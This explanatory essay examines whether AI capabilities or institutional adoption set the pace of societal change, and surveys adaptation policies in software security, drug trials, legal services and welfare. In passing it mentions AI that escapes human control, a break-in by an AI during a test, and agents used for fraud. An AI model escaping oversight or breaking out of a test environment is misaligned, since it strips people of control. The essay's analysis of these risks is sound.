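| Today's methods | Large neural networks turn out not to be enough | New methods, which AI may help to find |
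| Harder research | The easy discoveries come first | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| New concepts | Models trained on human ideas can't form their own | Groups of models, learning from experiments |
| Evaluation | People can't reliably score work that is better than theirs | AI that helps to write and mark tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public anger lead to limits | Economic pressure, rivalry between countries |

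Genewein and colleagues don't know whether any of these would stop progress or only slow it. They estimate that "effective" computing power, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, spending on hardware grows by a factor of 2.5, each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, and better methods make each computation three times as effective, which multiplies to about 11.

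On a rough estimate from this breakdown, if governments froze spending on AI hardware at its present level, effective computing power would still grow by a factor of 4.5 a year. A tenfold increase would take about 18 months rather than 11. The delay might be longer, because researchers need hardware to find better methods.

AI could also weaken some of the other constraints on progress. For example, keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, and training that many people took decades. If AI could do the same work, a company might run 18 times as many copies of it after little more than a year of growth in effective computing power. But the AI would first have to be as good at research as people are, and even then some experiments would take as long as they do now.

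Genewein and colleagues think policy could deliberately slow AI progress, and that this could relieve the pressure on societies to adapt quickly. They doubt that countries will coordinate well enough to agree on a slowdown, but add that a large accident or near miss could make further progress politically impossible even where it was technically feasible.

### How few companies control the frontier, and how soon others follow

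Governments could delay frontier AI more easily than most software because so few companies can build it. Five of the six companies in the White House accord develop frontier models, and the sixth, Nvidia, is the leading designer of the chips for training them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. US chip controls make use of this concentration. Skilled people are scarce too. Drago notes that Meta reportedly had to raise an offer from $1 billion to $1.5 billion to hire one researcher.

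A rule that bound these companies could therefore change when a capability first appears, but it would do less to keep the capability from spreading afterwards. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Nobody can recall such a model, and users can remove its safeguards.

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models trail the best American ones by about seven months. But the gap depends on the test. When the company Artificial Analysis added more secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks to its index, the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. These models may therefore be further behind on unfamiliar problems than on popular tests.

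High prices limit who can use a new AI capability, but prices are falling quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

Slowing the frontier would also delay this spread, because developers of open-weight models learn much of what they know from the leaders. But open-weight developers could keep catching up during a slowdown, and might overtake the leaders if the rules didn't apply to them. Without a slowdown, a government that first sees a dangerous capability in a closed American model may have well under a year to prepare before anyone can download a model with a similar capability.

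## Do institutions or capabilities set the speed at which AI changes society?

Even a model that anyone can download changes little until people find uses for it and reorganise their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this takes so long that it, rather than improvements in models, determines how fast AI changes society. If they are right, slowing the development of frontier models would do little to slow those changes, and speeding it up would bring few benefits sooner, so governments would do better to work on institutions.

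In a 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They therefore think neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the pace. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which took decades to change almost everything.

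### From a new method to everyday use

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that invention, product development and adoption each have their own speed limit. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan also separates adoption by individuals from the changes organizations must make to use AI. One person can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but a hospital may need new staffing, new contracts and sometimes a change in the law.

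| Stage | What limits its speed | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Researchers crowd into the same ideas | Benchmarks, which are standard tests of models |
| Products | A product has to be reliable as well as capable | Experiments comparing people with and without the product |
| Early adoption by individuals | People need time to learn, and some uses are unsafe | Surveys |
| Adaptation by organisations and society | Organisations, laws and norms have to change | Economic statistics |

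Reliability limits AI products because the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps in a job. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only about 67% of the time. That may be good enough for a first draft, but not for paying a company's bills.

Slow adoption can also hold back the technology itself. Makers of self-driving cars had to test them in real traffic to find out where they failed. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons this takes time: developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want a system tested on them while it still has faults. The limit is much weaker in mathematics and parts of programming, where a computer can check an answer without involving the public. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* warns that tasks that are easier to benchmark tend to be less like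 the complex work professionals do.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a product that did well in tests but badly in use is a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a reaction to infection that can quickly kill. Epic, a medical records software company, reported high accuracy from its own tests. In hospitals, the tool missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting the doctors' own suspicions. When researchers gave it only data from before patients had medical tests or treatment, it was no more accurate than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

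This failure shows how misleading a developer's own tests can be, but it is weak evidence that institutions hold AI back, because the model itself was bad. The second version is better evidence. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* cites a 2026 test at several hospitals in which this version gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 82% to 92% of the time. Yet only 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct, partly because most patients don't have sepsis, so even a good test produces many false alarms. When a hospital hasn't decided who must act on an alert, doctors may dismiss it. A better model would produce fewer false alarms, but the hospital would still have to decide who responds to alerts.

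Researchers also know little about how medical AI performs in practice. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* describes a review of more than 500 clinical AI studies. Nearly half relied on exam-style questions, and only 5% used real clinical data.

### Why electric motors took decades

Narayanan and Kapoor take much of their confidence from the history of electricity, as the economic historian Paul David and his colleagues have told it. Thomas Edison built power stations in London and Manhattan in 1881, but by 1900 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

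A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long steel shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Many owners who bought electric motors kept this arrangement, using each motor to turn a section of shaft for a group of machines, and saved relatively little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then do without the shafts, build lighter factories on a single floor, place machines in the order materials passed through them, and alter one department without shutting down the whole plant.

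*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that owners were slow to do this because their old factories still worked and it didn't pay to scrap them. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. American manufacturers' output, relative to the labour and capital they used, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919 and by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. This growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of industries.

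This boom had other causes besides the reorganisation of factories. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914 as power companies built larger stations and connected them in regional networks, which they could do partly because individual towns no longer regulated them. Mass immigration from Europe also ended, and by the 1920s industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to use workers efficiently. The technology and the institutions were improving at the same time, and the history doesn't show how much each contributed to the delay.

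Other technologies followed a similar pattern. Steam power required moving workers into factories, and computers required companies to reshape their administration (IMF, 2025). AI has an advantage over steam, electricity and computers because a company can use it on computers it already owns, without putting up a new building. But someone still has to redesign the work, decide which files an AI agent may open and take responsibility for its mistakes. The history of electricity is therefore a good reason to expect a delay, but not a 40-year one.

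### The slowest step

A bottleneck is the slowest step in a process, which limits the whole however fast the other steps become. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, of which researchers spend four on discovering it and eight on clinical trials and approval. If AI makes discovery *s* times as fast, the total time in years is

4/s + 8

With discovery ten times as fast, this comes to 8.4 years. A tenfold improvement in one step has shortened the whole by only 30%.

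| Change | Discovery | Trials and approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| Discovery is ten times as fast | 0.4 years | 8 years | 8.4 years |
| Discovery takes no time | 0 years | 8 years | 8 years |
| Trials and approval take half as long | 4 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| Discovery is ten times as fast, and trials and approval take half as long | 0.4 years | 4 years | 4.4 years |

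Halving the time for trials and approval saves four years, as much as making discovery instantaneous. The saving is the same whether or not AI has accelerated discovery, but it is a third of the total time without AI and almost half with it, so better AI makes reform more valuable.

The calculation understates AI's potential effect because it treats the two steps as independent. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI picked better candidates and two in ten succeeded, the same number of trials would produce twice as many new drugs without any change in the rules. Each drug would still take eight years to get through, so patients waiting for a particular cure would notice little difference, but medicine as a whole would advance faster.

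Economists have applied the same reasoning to entire economies. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* draws on work by Aghion, Jones and Jones, who argue that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Automating most tasks would therefore have very different effects from automating all of them. If AI did 90% of a job instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the job would go ten times as fast. At 99% it would go 100 times as fast, and at 100% people wouldn't limit it at all. Much of the disagreement about AI's effects is about whether some essential step will always depend on people or on something else AI can't speed up, such as a patient's response to a drug.

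### The chart of four positions

In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues announced a nonprofit research group, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and explained its purpose with a chart. The chart plots how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects.

| | Pay little attention to bottlenecks | Take bottlenecks seriously |
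|---|---|---|
| **Take AI's potential seriously** | Many chief executives of AI companies, and some of the industry's strongest critics | Kapoor and colleagues |
| **Don't take AI's potential seriously** | People who expect little from AI anyway | People who want to protect existing professions, organisations and rules |

They call the top-left position technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will transform society by itself and overcome every bottleneck. Executives express this belief when they promise a century of progress within a few years. Kapoor and colleagues think that some critics of these companies share it, because these critics treat slowing capability progress as the main way to keep society safe. Both groups expect capabilities to transform society, but they disagree about whether the result will be good.

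People in the bottom-right corner are good at finding bottlenecks but tend to stop there, whereas Kapoor and colleagues would also ask how to loosen them. They say that few people combine this interest in institutions with high expectations of AI, so they call that combination the missing quadrant. They have a reason to stress this, since they are promoting a new organisation. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they grant that slowing change can provide valuable time.

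Their description of the critics is only partly fair. Someone who wants to stop superintelligence believes people can choose whether to build it, which is not determinism. A critic can accept that hospitals will take decades to benefit from AI and still fear a system that escapes human control, because such a system could do harm without hospitals adopting it.

### What the figures for 2026 show

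More than a billion people now use AI, so lack of access no longer holds back adoption in much of the world. But a user may be someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month or a programmer who runs agents all day, so hours of use would be more informative. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* combine the 2024 finding that generative AI was used for 0.5% to 3.5% of US work hours with an estimate that it raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. These figures imply a productivity gain of about a quarter for each hour of use. If people used AI for 10% of their working hours with the same gain, productivity would be 2.5% higher in total, not each year. To transform the economy, AI would have to be used for many more hours or make each of them far more productive.

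In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, whose title contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's view, puts average growth in the 2010s at 1.1%. Productivity is growing nearly twice as fast as it did then, and AI may be part of the reason. But 2.1% was at the low end of the range for the past two years. AI models became far more capable over that period, so if capabilities set the pace, productivity growth should have been rising.

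Slow growth doesn't prove that AI is failing, either. The same article cites a warning that productivity might dip at first, because companies have to invest heavily in reorganising before they benefit. Even during the factory boom of the 1920s, productivity in the US private economy as a whole rose by only about 22% in ten years, or 2% a year, by the estimates that David and Wright use. (Those estimates count capital as well as labour, so they aren't directly comparable with output per hour.) The 2026 figure rules out an economy that AI has already made explosively productive, but it could also fit an early stage of something like electrification.

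In December 2026 the International Business Times reported that labour's share of US gross domestic income (pay and benefits) was 49.6% in the third quarter, putting 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This is weak evidence that AI is replacing workers, because the share has been drifting downwards since about 1970 and can fall without anyone losing a job or taking a pay cut. For example, if pay and other income (mostly profits and rent) each start at 50, and other income rises by 1.6% while pay stays the same, labour's share drops from 50% to 49.6%. High profits from selling chips could contribute to such a fall before the chips' buyers had replaced any workers.

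To tell these explanations apart, economists would have to compare companies and occupations that use AI heavily with similar ones that don't. If AI is replacing workers, pay and hiring should fall most where companies use it most.

### Does AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

Many people think the history of electricity is a poor guide to AI because AI is spreading much faster. ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in about two months. Within two years of its release, a larger share of American adults were using generative AI than had used personal computers at a similar stage.

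Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and that people used their computers for longer. In their guide on AI as Normal Technology, they also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1% of users used them on a given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

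The guide plays down ChatGPT's early growth on the grounds that the number of users apparently only doubled in the following year. That argument is much weaker now that more than a billion people use AI of some kind. The distinction between having access to AI and changing how one works has held up better. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They think it feels much faster than it is because people now have to decide about each new capability as soon as they hear of it, whereas the high price of computers once gave them years to get used to the idea of owning one.

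### Can agents or new companies avoid the bottlenecks?

If an AI agent could do a whole job, an organisation wouldn't need to fit AI into its employees' work. Software is the best place to look for this, because AI is especially capable there, programmers have adopted it very quickly and few regulations stand in the way. Yet AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, from June 2026, finds no sign of the mass layoffs that many people predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the work to a sandwich, in which people decide what to build, AI writes much of the code, and people make sure the result works for the customer. If writing code took half of an engineer's time and AI did it instantly, the engineer would at most become twice as productive.

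Part of their evidence comes from New York, which in March 2025 became the first US state to ask employers about AI in their notices of mass layoffs. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year. Willison (2026), who highlights this evidence, agrees that the data still don't support the idea that AI is causing mass unemployment. But a company may not want to blame AI publicly, and it doesn't have to file a notice if it stops hiring junior programmers.

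Radiology is an older example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan notes that the reason doesn't seem to be that anyone has found something radiologists do better than AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

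These examples count against the idea that jobs vanish once AI passes a threshold, but they can't show that people will always be needed to decide and deliver. Agents are already taking over parts of both. An agent that can talk to customers, work out what they want and test its own product would leave much less of that work to people, and software companies might then shrink quickly.

New companies are another possible way around the bottlenecks. Factory owners kept their steam-era buildings because the buildings still worked, but a new company could design its factory around electric motors. In the same way, a new accounting firm could give most of its work to agents from the first day and undercut firms with thousands of employees. Established firms would have to copy it or close, so the industry would change even if their managers were slow to accept AI.

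Narayanan and Kapoor reply on AI as Normal Technology that many bottlenecks lie outside the company. A new drug company has to run the same trials as an old one, and no start-up can replace the air traffic control system, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology. Competition can also use up the gains from AI. If lawyers on both sides of a dispute use AI to write longer and better arguments, each may have to work as hard as before, and the judge has more to read. New companies will therefore probably speed up change most in industries such as software and advertising, where they need few permits, and least in medicine.

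Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a superintelligence would overcome even these obstacles, though some expect it to. They argue that a better technical design doesn't give an AI system legal permission to act, or data that nobody has collected yet. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. They expect any error to be wholesale rather than slight.

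### Harm that needs no wide adoption

A hospital can't benefit from AI until its staff change how they work, but a criminal can use AI to do harm even if nobody else adopts it. Ben Colman, whose company Reality Defender sells protection against AI-generated fakes, told PYMNTS that new kinds of fraud reach banks' call centres three to six months after each new capability comes out. AI agents already file a false claim, forge the documents and pass the voice check on the follow-up call. Colman said attackers adopt new methods within weeks, whereas defenders have to wait for their organisations to buy something. The bottlenecks that delay AI's benefits therefore also delay defences against its misuse, but barely slow the attackers.

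Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does its harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which leaves many opportunities to intervene. They don't expect to make the models themselves safe from misuse. In a 2024 essay listed in *The newsletter at a glance*, they compare this to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They would rather strengthen the defenses an attacker has to get past, such as a bank's identity checks. They also think that trying to keep powerful models in a few hands makes matters worse, because the shock is more sudden when the models finally get out. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that they underestimate how hard AI will be to control.

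The Hugging Face break-in is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's answer. The harm came during a test, before there was any product, customer or change in working habits. They could reply that better isolation and monitoring would have prevented it, and that neither requires slowing frontier AI development. That is probably true of this case. But the company would have needed those precautions before it ran the test, so it would have had no extra time even though AI may take decades to spread through the economy.

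Capabilities set the pace for harms of this kind, even if institutions set it for most of the benefits. Slower progress in frontier AI could give banks and software companies more time to build defences without delaying new drugs much, as long as clinical trials remain the slowest step in getting those drugs to patients.

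## What would adapting institutions to AI consist of?

Supporters of adaptation want more than better defences against AI-assisted fraud. RAND (2026), a US research institute, argues that resilience should be the central goal of public policy on AI. Hardly anyone opposes resilience, so the idea is useful only once someone specifies what hospitals, courts, tax offices and software companies would do differently.

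### Avoid, defend, remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) take AI capabilities and their spread as given and ask how society can reduce the resulting harm. They compare this to climate policy, in which governments try to cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that will happen anyway.

Advocates of adaptation look beyond the models because governments lose control of models as more developers catch up. The computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. A government can watch a few large developers closely, but watching hundreds of small ones would be difficult and intrusive. Some developers release models without any safeguards. Restrictions also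 hinder good uses. A model that refuses to discuss viruses, so as not to help terrorists, is less useful to medical students.

For AI misuse to do harm, someone has to attempt it, the attempt has to succeed, and damage has to follow. Avoidance makes people less able or less willing to try. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy reduces the damage if it does.

Bernardi and colleagues' main example is spear phishing, scam messages tailored to the recipient. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write thousands of such emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal designs and sell them to a foreign government. To avoid the attack, the company could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find. To defend against it, the company could train staff, flag suspicious emails, and let only a few people open sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval.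 As a remedy, it could keep false designs among the real ones, so that the buyer wouldn't know which to trust.

Bank fraud needs other remedies. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most customers who are tricked into sending money to fraudsters. The customer's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. This protects victims and gives both banks a reason to invest in preventing fraud.

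Modest measures can add up to a large reduction in losses because their effects multiply. If criminals make 10,000 attempts, 1% succeed and each success costs $50,000, the total loss is $5 million. Halving the attempts, the success rate and the cost of each success cuts the loss to $625,000. But if AI then lets the criminals make ten times as many attempts, the loss rises to $6.25 million, more than the original loss. The best defences are therefore those that still work when attacks become cheaper and more convincing. A rule that two people must approve every large payment should stay useful for longer than teaching staff to look for bad grammar, which is already of little use.

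Most of the people who would carry out these measures don't build AI models. An essay on risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that current rules rely too much on AI developers, who often lack the necessary expertise. After Hurricane Katrina, one of the essay's examples, the authorities spent $14.5 billion on flood control, but run-down public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. Safeguards inside a model, like levees, are worth having, but people also need protection when they fail.

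The framework is less convincing for AI that escapes human control. Bernardi and colleagues apply it to a gradual handover of important decisions to AI. One remedy in that case is for government agencies to take power away from harmful AI systems, which assumes the agencies are still able to do so.

### The adaptation buffer

Even if a government can't stop a dangerous capability from spreading, it may have some time before everyone has it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer. It starts when a capability first appears at the frontier and ends when it is widely available, though Toner would start preparing even earlier if researchers can clearly see the capability coming.

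Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks keeping dangerous models out of criminals' hands forever is the wrong goal. A government can keep track of who leads in AI by watching the largest data centres. Keeping a novice from using AI to engineer smallpox is harder, because the model needed to do it keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Since ordinary soil contains a little uranium, inspectors would eventually have to suspect anyone with enough land.

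The length of the buffer depends on how quickly other developers follow the leader. Suppose a company finds in January that its new model can break into power grids, and someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model in August. Defenders have seven months to prepare, which is about how far the best open-weight models trail the frontier now. If tests of earlier models had revealed the danger the previous October, defenders would have had ten months. If the open-weight model had also come three months later, they would have had 13.

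Slowing the leading AI developer doesn't necessarily lengthen the buffer, the time between the leader reaching a capability and its followers catching up. If the followers depend on copying the leader, the buffer starts and ends later but doesn't get longer. If they can advance without copying it, the buffer shrinks. Defenders gain time for general preparations, such as replacing old software, but no extra time to use the leader's model to find exactly what to fix.

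Toner suggests that governments could use the buffer to help power companies and other infrastructure providers rework their security, and to encourage developers to build the best models into widely used defensive software. To defend against engineered viruses, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, monitor disease more closely and fund antivirals that work against many viruses. She says these are only sketches because she isn't an expert in either field. Seven months may be enough to fix a known software flaw or buy masks, but not to develop a new class of antiviral, so the slower projects have to start before anyone knows exactly what they will be for.

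Toner acknowledges that this might not work. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is less optimistic about adapting to machines more capable than humans.

Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. If a country's main protection is keeping models out of the wrong hands, one cheaper training method could undo it, whereas defences spread across society won't all fail together. They add that resilience doesn't impose costs on AI companies. That makes it easier for the companies to accept, but leaves hospitals, banks and schools paying for protection against a danger they didn't create.

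### Letting benefits through and limiting harm

Adaptation includes reforms that help people benefit from AI and reforms that protect them from it. The table gives examples from four fields.

| Field | Reform that lets benefits through | Reform that limits harm | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software security | Give more defenders access to AI that finds flaws | Prove that important programs can't fail in certain ways | Programmers, and whoever runs the software |
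| Drug trials | Test several drugs in one trial | Withdraw drugs quickly if later trials fail | Drug regulators, hospitals, drug companies |
| Legal services | Let companies offer AI advice at low prices | Make someone answer for bad advice | Courts, legislatures, lawyers' professional bodies |
| Income support and tax | Help workers move to new jobs | Replace lost income | Legislatures, tax and benefit offices |

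### Software security

AI has made the most measurable difference in software security. Programmers usually look for bugs by testing, which can only show that a program works on the inputs they try. Formal verification proves that a program behaves in a certain way on every input its specification covers. Formal verification used to be too slow for most software. Verifying the core of one small operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

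In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code, and had found bugs that went unnoticed for years. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by running them on unusual inputs. Claude proved that 239 of the project's test programs would finish without crashing or corrupting memory on any input under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs apply to a model of a computer with a RISC-V chip running Linux. Most laptops use other chips, for which the compiled code is different.

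Google DeepMind has used AI to verify the compiled encryption code in the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The agents flagged 1% of the work for people to review.

A proof can show only that a program matches a description of what it should do, and somebody has to write that description. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. A program can also let the wrong person into an account without crashing.

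An Anthropic experiment shows how much a good description helps. The company asked Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 known bugs of this second kind, in which software breaks one of its own rules. The model read the code and tested its guesses. It found 11 bugs when it had to work out the rules itself and 20 when researchers supplied them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). The newer Mythos 5.2 found 15 without being told the rules. Some of these successes may come from memory, since recent models could recall most of the older bugs, but Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine bugs that no model could recall.

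Programmers can also limit how much code attackers can reach, which protects against undiscovered flaws. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a scan of 25 open-source projects for needlessly exposed code and conflicting settings. After the scan, the developers of OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, put about a fifth of its code out of reach of anyone who hasn't logged in.

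Criminals as well as defenders can use AI to find software flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan note that programs have found bugs faster than any human for years, and that these tools are free. Defenders have benefited more, partly because they have fuller access to their own systems. But in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds knocked major websites offline, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk again. They want governments to fund mock attacks on these organisations and rewards for experts who report flaws, including flaws outside tech companies' products.

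Finding a flaw helps only if somebody can fix it. When researchers disclosed flaws in the web programming language PHP in autumn 2026, most of the exposed servers were running versions too old to have an official patch, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI Can Prevent More System Outages*. Rushed patches can also cause failures. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz blames them for some of the system failures of one week in November. So besides an AI model that writes patches, a hospital needs a spare system to test them on and staff to do the testing.

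### Drug trials

If AI finds promising drugs faster than anyone can test them, regulators and hospitals could, for example, change trials to test several drugs at once and compare them all with the same group of untreated patients. Four separate trials with 1,000 patients on each drug and 1,000 in each comparison group need 8,000 patients. Sharing one comparison group of 1,000 reduces this to 5,000.

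Britain showed in 2020 how fast such a trial can be. Its RECOVERY trial tested several treatments for Covid-19 in ordinary hospitals, with little paperwork. Within about three months it found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by a third. The trial was this fast partly because Covid patients were plentiful and doctors knew within weeks whether each had survived, so trials for some other diseases would take longer. For example, a trial of a drug meant to prevent dementia over ten years couldn't show in three months whether the drug works, however well it was organised.

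Kapoor and colleagues ask what prevents drug developers from replacing some tests with computer simulations. In 2022 the US Congress removed one obstacle by dropping a 1938 requirement to test drugs on animals before people. But a simulation can replace a test only if it predicts what happens in patients, and checking that requires conventional trials.

Regulators can also approve a drug on early evidence and ask for proof later, but a drug that doesn't work can then stay on the market for years. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature births, on condition that its maker ran another trial. The results, reported in 2019, showed that the drug didn't work, yet it stayed on the market until 2023. For 12 years, pregnant women had injections that probably did them no good. If AI leads companies to submit many more drugs, regulators will be more tempted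 to approve them early. Such mistakes will then be more frequent unless regulators can set firm deadlines for the later trials and withdraw drugs that fail them.

### Legal services

Low-income Americans get too little help or none with about nine in ten of their serious civil legal problems, such as evictions and debts. AI could give many of them cheap advice, but most US states allow only lawyers to give legal advice or own law firms. Legislatures and state supreme courts could relax both rules. Arizona has allowed non-lawyers to own law firms since 2021, and in 2020 Utah began letting companies try new kinds of legal service under supervision.

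In May 2025, England's regulator of solicitors approved Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. The client has to approve each step, and the system may not suggest case law because language models sometimes invent cases. Named solicitors remain responsible for the system's work, which makes this a useful model for other countries. It is less suitable for evictions or custody disputes, where a mistake could lead to someone losing their home or custody of their child.

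Without such checks, customers can pay for help that doesn't work. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission announced that DoNotPay would pay $193,000 for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. Requiring a solicitor to check everything would prevent some of these failures but bring back much of the cost AI was supposed to remove. A regulator could instead require full checks only where mistakes would be serious or hard to reverse.

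Cheaper legal help also leads to more claims. If AI doubled the number of small claims and the number of judges stayed the same, people would wait longer for a decision. A government that opens the market for legal advice therefore also has to expand or simplify the courts.

### Income support and tax

Nobody knows how many jobs AI will eliminate, so a government might prefer support that starts automatically when needed. US unemployment insurance already works partly this way, paying for extra weeks in states where unemployment is high. Legislatures could make these extra payments larger or have them last longer, and still spend little if mass unemployment never happened.

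Wage insurance helps people who find new work at lower pay. Until 2022, an American over 50 who lost a job because of foreign competition could get half the difference between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years. Economists found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The programme could cover workers who lose their jobs to AI, but layoffs rarely have a single cause, so covering everyone who loses a job would be simpler.

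People wouldn't have to prove anything to receive a universal payment. But paying $1,000 a month to each of about 265 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, around three-fifths of all federal revenue. In an American experiment, 1,000 people who received this amount for three years worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. That isn't a large drop, but the experiment can't show what would happen if everyone received the money and paid the taxes to fund it.

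AI could reduce the revenue for such programmes just as more people need them. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. If five percentage points of national income move from wages to profits, tax revenue falls by 0.5% of national income. The government could raise taxes on profits, or tax the use of AI directly. Taxing profits is probably better, because a tax on use would discourage a hospital from adopting AI even where it helped patients and replaced no staff. However, companies can move profits abroad.

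Getting money to the right people is difficult too. During the pandemic, the United States expanded unemployment benefits in a hurry, and by an official estimate fraudsters took more than $100 billion. AI makes it easier to forge documents and invent applicants. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White therefore want credentials that let people prove they are real and unique without revealing who they are.

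India's Aadhaar system shows both the value and the danger of checking identities on a large scale. It identifies more than 1.3 billion people by fingerprints or other bodily features. As part of a wider set of digital services, it helped hundreds of millions of people gain access to banking and let the government pay benefits directly. But when the system failed to recognise people, some of the poorest lost food rations and pensions. Weyl and colleagues also warn that a government can use such a system for surveillance. A benefit office could reduce the harm from failed checks by paying people while it investigates, though it would also pay some fraudsters.

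### Private regulators with a public licence

Civil servants may not have the skills or the time to write detailed rules for each of these fields. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2019 that governments create a market for regulation. A government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that missed its targets.

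A private regulator could pay engineers well and change its methods without waiting for a new law. But companies might choose the most lenient regulator, as they might with evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Assigning each company a regulator would prevent this but remove some of the competition among regulators.

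The design works best where accidents are common enough to show which regulators prevent them better. A government can compare two regulators of self-driving cars after a few million journeys. But if one regulator of frontier models allowed a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe and another allowed 0.1%, most likely neither would have had a catastrophe after ten years. For such risks, the government would have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise it was trying to get from them.

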